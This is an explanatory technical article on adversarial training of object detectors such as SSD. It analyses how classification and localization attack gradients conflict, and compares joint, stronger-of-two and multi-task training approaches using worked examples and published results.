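# Conflict between classification and localization robustness in adversarially trained object detectors

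## Object detectors, attacks on their two losses, and adversarial training

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry has a class label such as "dog" or "bus", a confidence score, and a rectangle (the bounding box) that marks where the object is. Self-driving cars and surveillance systems rely on detectors. Like other image networks, detectors fail on adversarial examples, which are images whose pixels an attacker has changed very slightly so that the network gets them wrong. The usual defence is adversarial training, which generates such images during training and teaches the network to handle them. This is more complicated for a detector because it both classifies objects and places boxes, and the image change that most harms classification differs from the one that most harms box placement. Several papers argue that the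 two kinds of change interfere with each other and make adversarial training less effective.

### One image through a detector

Liu, Anguelov and colleagues (2015), in *SSD*, described the Single Shot MultiBox Detector, which is used in much of this research. It is a one-stage detector, meaning that a single pass through the network produces all boxes and labels. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions, then classify and refine them. Although SSD is old, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) still chose it in *LipSSD*, partly because so many robustness studies use it.

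SSD first passes an image, scaled to 300 × 300 pixels, through a backbone, a network originally built for image classification. The backbone turns the pixels into feature maps, which are grids whose cells each hold numbers describing one patch of the image. Further layers shrink the grid step by step, so that SSD can detect small objects on the fine grids and large objects on the coarse ones. SSD places four or six default boxes of fixed shape over each cell, 8,732 in all. For each box, small filters compute a score for every class, including "background", and four offsets that shift the box's centre and change its width and height. With 20 object classes, each box gets 21 scores and 4 offsets, for a total of more than 200,000 numbers per image.

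Nearly all of these boxes are background or duplicates. The last step, non-maximum suppression (NMS), discards boxes that score below 0.01. Then, for each class, it keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. It returns at most 200 detections.

Classification and localization share a backbone, so damage to its features affects both. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) pointed out that they also interact in non-maximum suppression (NMS), because class scores help decide which boxes are kept. An attack that changed only the scores could therefore make the detector output a badly placed box by ranking it above a better one.

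### The two losses

Training needs a number for how wrong the network is. SSD first matches default boxes to the true boxes in the image: each true box gets the default box that overlaps it best, plus any other default box that overlaps it by more than half. Matched boxes are positives and the rest are negatives, which ought to come out as background. The total loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\left(L_{cls} + \alpha L_{loc}\right)$$

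where $N$ is the number of matched boxes and $\alpha$ is a weight that Liu and colleagues set to 1 by cross-validation. The classification loss is a cross-entropy,

$$L_{cls} = -\sum_{i \in pos} \log \hat{p}_i(\text{true class}) \; - \sum_{i \in neg} \log \hat{p}_i(\text{background})$$

with $\hat{p}_i$ the probability that the network assigns for box $i$. The localization loss, which some papers call the regression loss, compares the predicted offsets $\hat{t}$ with the correct ones $t$:

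$$L_{loc} = \sum_{i \in pos} \; \sum_{m \in \{x,\,y,\,w,\,h\}} \text{smooth}_{L1}\left(\hat{t}_i^{\,m} - t_i^{\,m}\right)$$

The smooth L1 function is half the squared error for errors below 1 and grows linearly beyond that.

The localization loss includes only matched boxes, while the classification loss also includes up to three background boxes for every match. SSD selects the background boxes with the highest current classification loss. An attack on the localization loss therefore gains nothing by making empty sky look like an aeroplane. Neither loss has an upper bound. For example, if the predicted probability of a box's correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.001, its contribution to the classification loss rises from about 0.1 to 6.9.

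Two losses are the simplest case of the problem, and other detectors often add a third. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, give the general form of the loss as a weighted combination of classification, box regression and often objectness, which scores whether a box contains anything. YOLO detectors have this third term, and Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, argue that attacks on them should take it into account.

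### Building an attack

An attacker who can change an image without limit can defeat any detector, so the experiments set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most any pixel value may change on the scale from 0 to 255. Most of the detector studies use ε = 8, about 3% of the range. Zhang and Wang found that changes of this size were noticeable in their example image, though not severe. The notation $S(x)$ means the set of all images within the budget of $x$.

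Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest useful attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L\right)$$

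The attack changes the image while keeping the weights fixed, the reverse of ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues explained its success by the number of inputs. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, changing each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the output increases the output by $\varepsilon m n$. A 300 × 300 colour image has 270,000 inputs, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the output.

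Networks are only roughly linear, so one big step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes several smaller steps of size $a$. It recomputes the gradient each time and pulls the result back into the allowed set whenever it strays outside:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\left(x^t + a \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L\right)\right)$$

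Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points and kept reaching similar loss values. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They tested small image classifiers, however, and on detectors PGD's settings matter a good deal. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, tried step sizes from ε/10 to ε and found ε/4 the most damaging. Earlier detector studies had used steps of size ε, and Li and colleagues concluded that those studies had overestimated the robustness of their detectors.

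FGSM and PGD work on any loss, and a detector offers a choice. In the notation of Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, the two single-task attacks are

$$A_{cls}(x) = \arg\max_{x' \in S(x)} L_{cls}(x'), \qquad A_{loc}(x) = \arg\max_{x' \in S(x)} L_{loc}(x')$$

and the joint attack looks for one image that raises the sum:

$$A_{joint}(x) = \arg\max_{x' \in S(x)} \left[L_{cls}(x') + L_{loc}(x')\right]$$

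Papers that call the localization loss a regression loss write $A_{reg}$ for the localization attack. Experiments only approximate these maxima, so "the classification attack" in an experiment means the image that FGSM or PGD produces when used to increase the classification loss.

### Adversarial training, and the choice a detector leaves open

Goodfellow and colleagues already trained on their own attacks, giving clean and altered images equal weight in the loss. On handwritten digits this cut a network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues then put the idea into the form that almost everyone now uses, a minimum over a maximum:

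$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is training, which looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low loss even on the worst allowed image. In practice, each training step attacks the current network, then updates the weights on the attacked images as if they were ordinary data.

A classifier has one loss, which serves as both the inner and outer loss in the formula. A detector's loss is a sum of several terms, so the attack can take several forms, as Li and colleagues observe. Under a literal reading of the formula, the inner loss should be the same sum as the outer loss, which makes the joint attack the right one. Lébé and colleagues, however, write the attack's objective and the training loss as two separate functions.

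There are decent reasons to doubt the literal reading. The inner maximum cannot be found in practice, and a search of one or ten steps along the sum of two conflicting gradients may find only a weak approximation to it. The sum was also chosen partly for convenience. Cross-validation on clean images set $\alpha$ to 1, and the image with the highest sum is not guaranteed to hurt detection most. Zhang and Wang therefore build one attack per task and train on whichever gives the higher total loss, a scheme they call MTD (here, stronger-of-two training). Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, object that an attack built from one loss may leave the other branch of the detector largely unharmed, and they return to a modified joint attack.

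### How the experiments keep score

Nearly all of these studies report mean average precision (mAP). It relies on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a true object that hasn't already been matched to a more confident detection. For each class, one ranks the detections by confidence and works down the list. Recall, the share of true objects found, rises, while precision, the share of detections that are correct, tends to fall. Average precision summarizes the resulting precision-recall curve in one number, and mAP is its mean over classes. Clean mAP is measured on unaltered images and robust mAP on attacked ones.

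The usual datasets are PASCAL VOC, with 20 classes, about 16,500 training images and 4,952 test images, and the harder MS-COCO, with 80 classes, roughly 120,000 training images and 5,000 test images. Papers define "mAP" differently. Nguyen and colleagues reserve it for an average over several IoU thresholds, which gives much lower numbers. On MS-COCO, the original SSD scored 41.2 at a threshold of 0.5 and 23.2 when averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The robustness figures for SSD are mostly computed at the 0.5 threshold only.

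Chen and colleagues' measurements on an undefended SSD, with ε = 8 on PASCAL VOC, give a sense of scale:

| Images | mAP (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean | 75.2 |
| Classification attack, one step (FGSM) | 16.2 |
| Classification attack, ten steps (PGD) | 1.2 |
| Localization attack, one step (FGSM) | 25.0 |
| Localization attack, ten steps (PGD) | 4.3 |

The mAP scores in the table don't show whether classification or localization failed in a given row, because a wrong label, a misplaced box and a missed object all lower mAP. The threshold also treats the two tasks unequally. A box shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with the original, so errors up to that size are not penalized, whereas a wrong label makes the whole detection count as an error.

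Few papers in this literature measure classification and localization errors separately. Liu and colleagues sorted SSD's false detections into poor localization, confusion between classes and confusion with background. *Relevance Attack on Detectors* (2020) also separates the two kinds of error by reporting label accuracy, IoU and recall individually. An attack can affect classification and localization very differently. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests detectors that work from laser scans. One attack caused fewer wrong predictions but left boxes badly rotated. Another sharply reduced mAP, but the objects that the detectors still recognized kept better-placed boxes.

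### Three meanings of "conflict"

The word "conflict" covers at least three different things in these papers, and a remedy for one need not touch the others.

Directional conflict is a conflict between the task gradients, which are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the pixels. If brightening a pixel raises the classification loss but lowers the localization loss, then to a first approximation a joint attack can raise only one of the two losses by changing that pixel. If this happens at many pixels, the joint attack may be weak against at least one task.

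Scale imbalance can arise because neither loss has an upper bound, so one can dominate their sum, a concern that Chen and colleagues raise. If the classification gradient is ten times the localization gradient at every pixel, the joint attack is effectively a classification attack. Capping or reweighting the losses can fix this, but it cannot make opposite gradient signs agree. Zhang and Wang's phrase "misaligned task gradients" covers differences in both direction and size, which is one reason the two are easy to confuse.

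Parameter competition occurs when a training update that helps a network on one task or one kind of image makes it worse on another. It involves parameter gradients, which are the gradients of a loss with respect to the network's weights. Dong and colleagues report this competition between clean and adversarial images. After a few training steps on one kind, the loss rose on most images of the other kind. That could happen even in a network with a single task. A conflict at the pixels also does not imply a conflict in the weights, because two attacks that push a pixel in opposite directions may exploit the same fragile feature, and one repair to that feature would then weaken both attacks.

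The three diagnoses lead to different predictions, which could help show which of them, if any, explains what limits robust detectors. If the main obstacle is directional conflict, training should improve when the two attacks are kept separate. If the problem is scale, a rebalanced joint attack should work about as well as separate attacks. If the two tasks compete for the network's weights, changing the attack should matter little, and changing the network or its starting point should matter more.

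## The mathematics of attacking two losses at once

A calculation with two short vectors is enough to produce both directional conflict and scale imbalance. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the pixels, and $g_l$ the gradient of the localization loss. An attack adds a change $\delta$ to the image, and no entry of $\delta$ may exceed ε in size. For small changes both losses are roughly linear in the pixels:

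$$L_{cls}(x+\delta) - L_{cls}(x) \approx g_c \cdot \delta, \qquad L_{loc}(x+\delta) - L_{loc}(x) \approx g_l \cdot \delta$$

If a loss were linear, FGSM would be the best possible attack on it. Its full step at pixel $i$ adds $\varepsilon|g_{c,i}|$ to the classification loss, the most that any change within the budget could add. Over the whole image, the classification attack raises the classification loss by $\varepsilon\|g_c\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. It also changes the localization loss by $\varepsilon\, g_l \cdot \text{sign}(g_c)$, which can be positive or negative. The joint attack follows $\text{sign}(g_c + g_l)$ and raises the total loss by $\varepsilon\|g_c + g_l\|_1$.

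### A three-pixel example

Take an image with three pixel values, $g_c = (3, -1, 2)$ and $g_l = (-1, 2, 1)$. In units of ε, the three attacks change the losses as follows:

| Attack | Direction per pixel | Classification loss | Localization loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | +, +, + | +4 | +2 | +6 |
| Classification | +, −, + | +6 | −2 | +4 |
| Localization | −, +, + | −2 | +4 | +2 |

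The two gradients have the same sign only at the third pixel. At the other two, the joint attack follows the larger gradient, so it sacrifices some localization loss at the first pixel and some classification loss at the second. Each single-task attack raises its own task's loss the most but lowers the other task's loss below its value on the clean image.

Two separate attacks, each on its own copy of the image, would raise their own losses by 6 and 4, or 10 together. The joint attack manages 6. The difference has a simple form:

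$$\|g_c\|_1 + \|g_l\|_1 - \|g_c + g_l\|_1 = 2\sum_{i\,:\,\text{signs differ}} \min\left(|g_{c,i}|, |g_{l,i}|\right)$$

How much directional conflict weakens the joint attack therefore depends on whichever gradient is smaller in magnitude at each pixel where their signs differ. The two gradients can differ in sign at half of all pixels and barely weaken the attack if one of them is close to zero at each of those pixels. Interpreting measured task gradients therefore requires their magnitudes as well as their signs.

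Multiplying $g_c$ by ten, as if the classification loss used a different unit, changes the sum to $(29, -8, 21)$, which has the same signs as the classification attack. The joint attack now raises the classification loss by 60 and lowers the localization loss by 2. Any factor above two is enough to flip the sign at the second pixel.

The two single-task attacks don't change, because multiplying a gradient by a positive number doesn't change its signs. Scale imbalance therefore doesn't affect how stronger-of-two training builds its two attacks, but it does affect which one is chosen. The method compares the attacks' total losses, here +58 and −16, and would choose the classification attack. If one loss is large enough on every image, the method becomes single-source training.

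Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, found this kind of dominance outside object detection. Their networks label the regions of an indoor photograph (segmentation), estimate depth and predict the orientation of surfaces. An attack on the summed loss damaged the three tasks in much the same pattern as an attack on segmentation alone. To balance the attack, they divide each task's gradient by that task's current loss, so that it targets the sum of the relative increases in loss. With ε = 8, on a network whose tasks shared the whole backbone, the average relative worsening across tasks was 59% under PGD on the summed loss and 89% under the balanced version.

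An attack on depth alone scored 106% on the same network, higher than either. Relative depth error has no upper limit, so severe damage to depth alone can outweigh moderate damage to all three tasks. The derivation above concerns total loss, and the attack that raises total loss the most can still do less damage than another attack on the reported metric, which for detectors is mAP.

### Why the joint attack is the strongest on paper

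Every one-step attack that changes each pixel by the full budget $\varepsilon$ has the form $\varepsilon s$, where $s$ is a vector of plus and minus ones. To first order, it changes the total loss by $\varepsilon\,(g_c + g_l)\cdot s$. This change is largest when $s$ matches the signs of $g_c + g_l$, as it does in the joint attack. A single-task attack can therefore at best equal the joint attack on total loss, to first order.

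A more general argument doesn't need the linear approximation. Zhang and Wang write the inner maximum of stronger-of-two training as a search over $S_{cls} \cup S_{loc}$. The first set contains the allowed images that maximize the classification loss, and the second contains those that maximize the localization loss. Both lie inside the full set of allowed images $S(x)$, so

$$\max_{x' \in S_{cls} \cup S_{loc}} L(x') \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(x')$$

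whatever the shape of the loss. An ideal joint attacker could always use the winning single-task image, and might find something worse for the detector. Stronger-of-two training minimizes a lower bound on the worst case, while ideal joint training would minimize the worst case itself. Zhang and Wang present the restriction as an advantage, because it lets each task guide an attack without interference from the other. That may be right about real, imperfect attacks. It cannot mean that the ideal adversary is stronger.

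### What else could explain a gain

If stronger-of-two training does produce a more robust detector than joint training, the reason may be that joint training searches less thoroughly for a strong attack. Zhang and Wang's algorithm starts from a random point within the budget and takes a single step of size ε for each loss. Stronger-of-two training therefore makes two attempts per image and keeps the stronger one, while plain joint training makes only one. A fair control would also give the joint attack two attempts, each from a random start.

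The sign step may also make the joint attack less effective. If the classification and localization losses have gradients of 5 and −4.9 at a pixel, the sum is only 0.1, but the step still moves that pixel by the full ε. A slight change elsewhere in the image could reverse the sign of the sum. In an attack on classification alone, the gradient of 5 is much less likely to change sign during the step.

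Curvature could also make the joint attack weaker than a single-task attack. Suppose that a loss with a linear change of $d$ actually changes by $d + \kappa d^2$, so that damage speeds up as it grows. In the three-pixel example, the joint attack then raises the total by $6 + 20\kappa$ and the classification attack by $4 + 40\kappa$. For any $\kappa$ above 0.1, the classification attack raises the total more because it concentrates its damage on one task. The subset argument still holds, since the exact joint maximum would be at least as high, but a single step along the summed gradient wouldn't find it.

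The explanation could also lie in the training data. Training on the stronger of two attacks exposes the detector to classification attacks on some images and localization attacks on others, each close to the worst case for its task. In the example, joint training uses an attack that raises the localization loss by 2, although an attack on localization alone can raise it by 4. The choice of attack may also change how the two losses affect the network's weights. More than one of these explanations could be true, and final mAP scores alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

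### Training on the maximum or the average

Research on image classifiers has partly tested training on a variety of attacks against selecting the strongest one. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tried to make one classifier resist several types of image change, including $\ell_\infty$ noise, which alters every pixel slightly, and $\ell_1$ noise, which is limited in total change and so can alter a few pixels a lot. Their "max" strategy builds one attack of each type for every image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Their "avg" strategy trains on all of them. Stronger-of-two training is the max strategy with two losses instead of two types of noise.

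On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they measured accuracy when the attacker may pick the worse type for each image:

| Training attacks | Accuracy against the worse type (%) |
|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 16.4 |
| $\ell_1$ only | 53.1 |
| Both, average | 59.4 |
| Both, maximum | 61.1 |
| Best possible without a trade-off | 66.2 |

Training on both types clearly beat training on one. Whether the network was trained on both attacks or only the stronger one mattered much less. The 1.7-point gap between these two options is about the size of the sampling error with 1,000 test images, and it shrank to half a point for $\ell_\infty$ noise combined with small rotations and shifts. If detectors behave similarly, more of the gain should come from including both types of attack than from selecting the stronger one.

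The analogy is flawed, though, because Tramèr and Boneh's two types of noise come from different sets of allowed images, so an attacker who can use both is stronger than one limited to a single type. A detector's two attacks share one set of allowed images, and choosing between them is weaker than searching that set freely. Their main theorem doesn't carry over either, because its proof needs two different sets. The theorem concerns a simple classification problem, from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues, with one reliable feature, which $\ell_1$ noise can flip, and many weak ones, which $\ell_\infty$ noise can flip. No classifier for this problem beats a coin toss on average over the two attacks.

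In their experiments on handwritten digits, a network trained against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ noise together (the last limits the Euclidean length of the change) appeared to resist all three, but attacks that don't use gradients cut its accuracy to about half. Training had flattened the network's loss so that gradients gave the attacker no direction, an effect known as gradient masking. When training uses attacks that take little compute, a low loss on them can therefore mean that the attacks have stopped working.

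*Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) describes stochastic adversarial training, which picks one type of attack at random for each training step. In a detector, picking the classification or the localization attack with equal probability would keep the variety of attacks without the selection. It would also halve the computation needed to build attacks.

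Zhang and colleagues studied a setting closer to the detector's, since their tasks share one image and one budget. They trained their indoor-scene network on attacks against each task alone, against the summed loss and against their balanced version of it, then tested every network with every attack. Under the balanced attack, average performance worsened by 20% to 29% after training on single-task attacks and by 16.6% after training on the summed loss. Correcting the scale of the losses made the attack stronger but did not measurably improve the defence, since training on the balanced attack also gave 16.6%. Training on the summed loss was the best simple choice here, even though one task dominated the sum. The comparison did not include training on the strongest of the single-task attacks.

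### When the losses disagree about the weights

Training moves the weights, so the next step is to repeat the first-order calculation there. Let $p_c$ and $p_l$ be the parameter gradients of the two losses. A training step of size $\eta$ subtracts $\eta(p_c + p_l)$ from the weights, which changes the losses by

$$\Delta L_{cls} \approx -\eta\left(\|p_c\|^2 + p_c \cdot p_l\right), \qquad \Delta L_{loc} \approx -\eta\left(\|p_l\|^2 + p_c \cdot p_l\right)$$

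where $\|\cdot\|$ is the ordinary Euclidean length. A negative inner product $p_c \cdot p_l$ slows both tasks down, but on its own it need not make either one worse. With the numbers of the earlier example, now used as parameter gradients, the inner product is −3 and the squared lengths are 14 and 6. Both losses still fall, by $11\eta$ and $3\eta$. If $p_c$ is ten times as large, the inner product becomes −30 and the localization loss rises by $24\eta$. Parameter competition in this form needs disagreement and unequal size together.

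Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define two parameter gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. They say conflict alone does no harm, because the summed gradient is still the right direction for lowering the summed loss. They argue that it does harm when one gradient is also much larger and the loss curves sharply. A step then improves the dominant task less than expected from the gradient and damages the other task more than expected.

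Their method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part. When the inner product is negative, it replaces each gradient by its projection onto the plane at right angles to the other:

$$p_c' = p_c - \frac{p_c \cdot p_l}{\|p_l\|^2}\, p_l, \qquad p_l' = p_l - \frac{p_c \cdot p_l}{\|p_c\|^2}\, p_c$$

In the example, $p_c'$ is $(2.5, 0, 2.5)$, which has no effect on the localization loss to first order. The combined step lowers the classification loss by $12.5\eta$ and the localization loss by about $5.4\eta$. Part of the improvement over the plain sum comes from a longer step, and at equal length the plain sum lowers the total loss slightly more. PCGrad mainly gives the weaker task a larger share of the reduction. If $p_c$ grows tenfold, the localization loss still falls by $5.4\eta$, whereas the plain step raised it.

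Yu and colleagues proved that one PCGrad step reaches a lower total loss than an ordinary gradient step if the gradients conflict strongly enough relative to their difference in size, the curvature is high and the step is large. They also reported gains of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning. The theory beyond a single step is limited. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad's steps don't optimize a clear objective and that its convergence theorem assumes two tasks with convex losses. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a detector like SSD, which has two losses that aren't convex in the weights.

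Later comparisons found no advantage for PCGrad and similar methods over a weighted sum of the losses. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained translation models from English into two languages at once. The specialized methods all gave results on the same trade-off curve as fixed weightings of the two losses. Coarse tuning of the learning rate caused six to seven times as much spread in the results as changing the random seed, which could easily make one method appear better than the others. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) found that a plain sum of losses with standard regularization matched or beat the specialized methods. They suspect that these methods work partly as regularizers.

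All of these experiments used ordinary images. In adversarial training, the attack also affects the parameter gradients. A classification attack produces a high classification loss and probably a large $p_c$, while a localization attack produces a high localization loss and probably a large $p_l$. Zhang and Wang's batches of 32 images can contain both kinds of attack, so each update averages over them. This might divide the updates more evenly between the tasks than a joint attack dominated by one loss. Showing this would require an experiment that records the parameter gradients and includes a joint attack with tuned loss weights as a control.

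### Can disagreement protect a network?

So far disagreement between the task gradients has looked like a nuisance for the defender, since it weakens the attacks used in training. It weakens a real attacker's joint attack too. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, built a theory on this. They define vulnerability as the largest change in loss that an attacker can cause within the budget, averaged over images. To first order it is proportional to the length of the loss gradient at the pixels. For $M$ tasks with pixel gradients $r_1, \dots, r_M$ and a loss averaged over the tasks, they derive

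$$\text{vulnerability} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\left(1 + \frac{2}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j<i}\frac{\text{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\text{Cov}(r_i, r_i)}\right)}$$

For two tasks, the vulnerability reduces to $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the tasks' gradients. It is 1 when the tasks are perfectly aligned ($\rho = 1$) and about 0.71 when they are unrelated ($\rho = 0$). For $M$ unrelated tasks, it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M}$.

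A detector's loss is the sum of its task losses. When the two gradients are unrelated and equal in size, a joint attack can raise this sum 1.41 times as much as an attacker could raise either loss alone, but the average damage per task is smaller. The three-pixel example follows the same pattern, with an average rise of 5 under two separate attacks and 3 under the joint one.

The assumptions are strong. All tasks must have gradients of the same typical size, which excludes scale imbalance, and the gradients must average to zero. Mao and colleagues justify the second assumption by saying that the model has converged, but convergence brings the average gradient close to zero only with respect to the weights, not the pixels. In their measurements, the joint gradient shrank as they added tasks, except when they added depth estimation. They attribute this exception to the wide range of depth values,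 which produces large losses and gradients.

They also tested attacks on a single task, where nothing cancels within the attack. They paired 11 indoor-scene tasks in all 110 ordered ways and compared the main task's robustness with that of a network trained on it alone. Under PGD with ε = 4, the paired network was more robust in 90 cases, and the average gain over all 110 pairs was 10%. However, for each pair they tried two weights for the auxiliary task and kept the more robust result. Even if the second task made no difference, the better of two runs would beat a single baseline run about two times in three, or in about 73 pairs. The second task does improve robustness, but by less than the 90 wins and the 10% average suggest.

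*Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 935 networks. It confirmed the benefit of extra tasks when the attacker's budget limited the Euclidean length of the change, as in Mao and colleagues' theorem. Extra tasks did not reliably help under the per-pixel limit that detector studies use, or with budgets above ε = 4. With larger backbones, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than networks trained on that task alone.

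They attribute the difference to how vulnerable each task is. Their theorem bounds the added vulnerability by the size of the new task's gradient plus that of the most vulnerable existing task. When all weights are equal, the bound doesn't depend on the number of tasks. This upper bound allows an increase but doesn't prove one. In their measurements, though, vulnerability often rose sharply when segmentation was added to the attacked tasks.

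Their data contain a clear case of one task protecting another. On a network trained for depth and segmentation, an attack on depth alone raised the depth error by 574%, while an attack on both tasks raised it by 199%. When they paired depth with a second, nearly identical depth task, the figures were 528% and 542%, so the protection disappeared. Either conflicting gradient directions or a segmentation loss large enough to dominate the sum would produce this pattern. In both cases, depth is protected only when the attacker targets both tasks.

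Reweighting the losses during training made PGD less damaging but did not help against Auto-PGD, a stronger attack that adjusts its step size. Ghamizi and colleagues found that tuned weights cut the rise in depth error under PGD from 574% to 125%. Under Auto-PGD, the error rose by 1,717% with equal weights and 1,827% with tuned ones, so the apparent gain had come from the weakness of the first attack. A detector trained with rebalanced losses could withstand a fixed-step attack for the same reason, so a fair test should include strong attacks on each loss separately as well as on their sum.

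## Measured disagreement between the two tasks in ordinary detectors

The strength that a joint attack loses on a real detector depends on how much the detector's classification and localization gradients disagree. Zhang and Wang made three measurements of this disagreement in a standard SSD trained only on clean images. Later papers on robust detectors cite their work as showing that the gradients are misaligned.

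### Attacks that cross from one task to the other

Zhang and Wang scored the two tasks separately instead of using mAP. They selected the default boxes that overlapped a true object with an IoU above 0.5 and took SSD's predictions for those boxes before NMS. They measured classification by the share of these boxes with the right label, regardless of where the predicted box lay, and localization by the average IoU between predicted and true boxes, regardless of label. They then attacked the images in a single step with ε = 8, using either the classification loss or the localization loss.

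Each attack lowered both the classification and localization scores, whether the images were built only to cause wrong labels or only to misplace boxes. The scores come from before NMS, so the boxes themselves must have moved. The drop in localization can't be due to altered class scores making NMS keep a worse box. Zhang and Wang attribute the effect to the shared backbone.

This is good evidence of a shared weakness, and it counts against any extreme directional conflict. Each single-task attack on the real SSD harmed the other task, whereas in the three-pixel example each attack lowered the other task's loss. But the gradients may still point in different directions. A step of ε = 8 is large for an undefended network, and an attack that goes beyond the range where the losses are roughly linear may damage the backbone's features so badly that both tasks suffer anyway.

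Zhang and Wang's chart compares only clean images and the two single-task attacks. Including random noise with the same perturbation budget would have shown how much of the cross-task damage any perturbation of that size would cause. Including a joint attack, scored in the same way, would have shown directly whether adding the losses weakens the attack against either task.

### The two gradients, pixel by pixel

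For their second measurement, Zhang and Wang made a scatter plot with one dot per pixel value, with the classification gradient on the horizontal axis and the localization gradient on the vertical axis. The two gradients covered different ranges of values, which suggests scale imbalance. The dots also spread away from the diagonal, where they would all lie if the two gradients were identical. Zhang and Wang conclude that the gradients have some directions in common but are not fully aligned.

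A dot can lie off the diagonal even when the two gradients have the same sign. Suppose the classification gradients at two pixels are 3 and 1, and the localization gradients are 1 and 3. Both dots lie off the diagonal, but the signs agree at each pixel, so FGSM produces the same image from either loss or from their sum. Only dots in the upper-left and lower-right quarters of the plot represent opposite signs. By the formula in the previous section, each of these dots weakens the joint attack by twice the smaller of the two gradient sizes. Zhang and Wang don't report the total of these reductions or the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

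Even unrelated gradients differ in sign at about half of all pixels, so considerable disagreement is expected. If the two gradients have equal typical sizes, bell-shaped distributions and a cosine of $\rho$, the joint attack raises each loss by a fraction $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ of what an attack on that loss alone would achieve, to first order. The same expression appears in Mao and colleagues' theorem. The fraction is 71% for unrelated gradients and falls to 50% only when the cosine reaches −0.5. A joint attack can therefore be fairly effective even when a scatter plot of the two gradients shows no clear pattern.

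### A map of many attacks on one image

For the third measurement, Zhang and Wang attacked a single clean image many times, each time starting from a different random point within the budget. They plotted the resulting images with t-SNE, which places high-dimensional data on a flat map and tends to keep close neighbours together. The classification and localization attacks partly overlapped, but each also had a large region of its own. A similar map in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* shows hardly any overlap.

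The t-SNE map is the weakest of the three measurements. It covers only one image, so it can't show what is typical. t-SNE also doesn't preserve distances, so the size of a gap or cluster on the map has no fixed meaning. And because the map compares pixels, two attacked images may lie far apart on it and still degrade the detector's output in the same way.

The scatter plot and the map are evidence that the two tasks partly disagree in an undefended detector. Zhang and Wang make the stronger claim that misaligned gradients can "obfuscate the subsequent adversarial training", and they later blame this conflict for the weaker results of joint training in their experiments. That claim is about gradients during adversarial training, which they did not measure.

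### The missing measurement on a robust detector

Adversarial training can change a detector's gradients a great deal. *FROD* (Awais, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) compared attacks on an ordinary detector with attacks on one made robust. The perturbations computed against the ordinary detector were barely perceptible, while those computed against the robust one formed visible patterns that resembled televisions and people. If both task gradients of a robust detector follow the shapes of objects, they might agree more than those of an ordinary detector, or they might oppose each other more sharply at the edges of objects. Measurements on an ordinary SSD can't show which happens.

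A proper test would compute the classification and localization gradients on many images, using checkpoints from several points in a detector's adversarial training. The images should include attacked ones as well as clean ones, because PGD recomputes the gradients after every step. The test would report the spread of cosines between the two gradients, their relative size, and how much strength the joint attack loses at pixels where their signs are opposite. It would then compare how far joint and single-task attacks with equal computation raise each loss.

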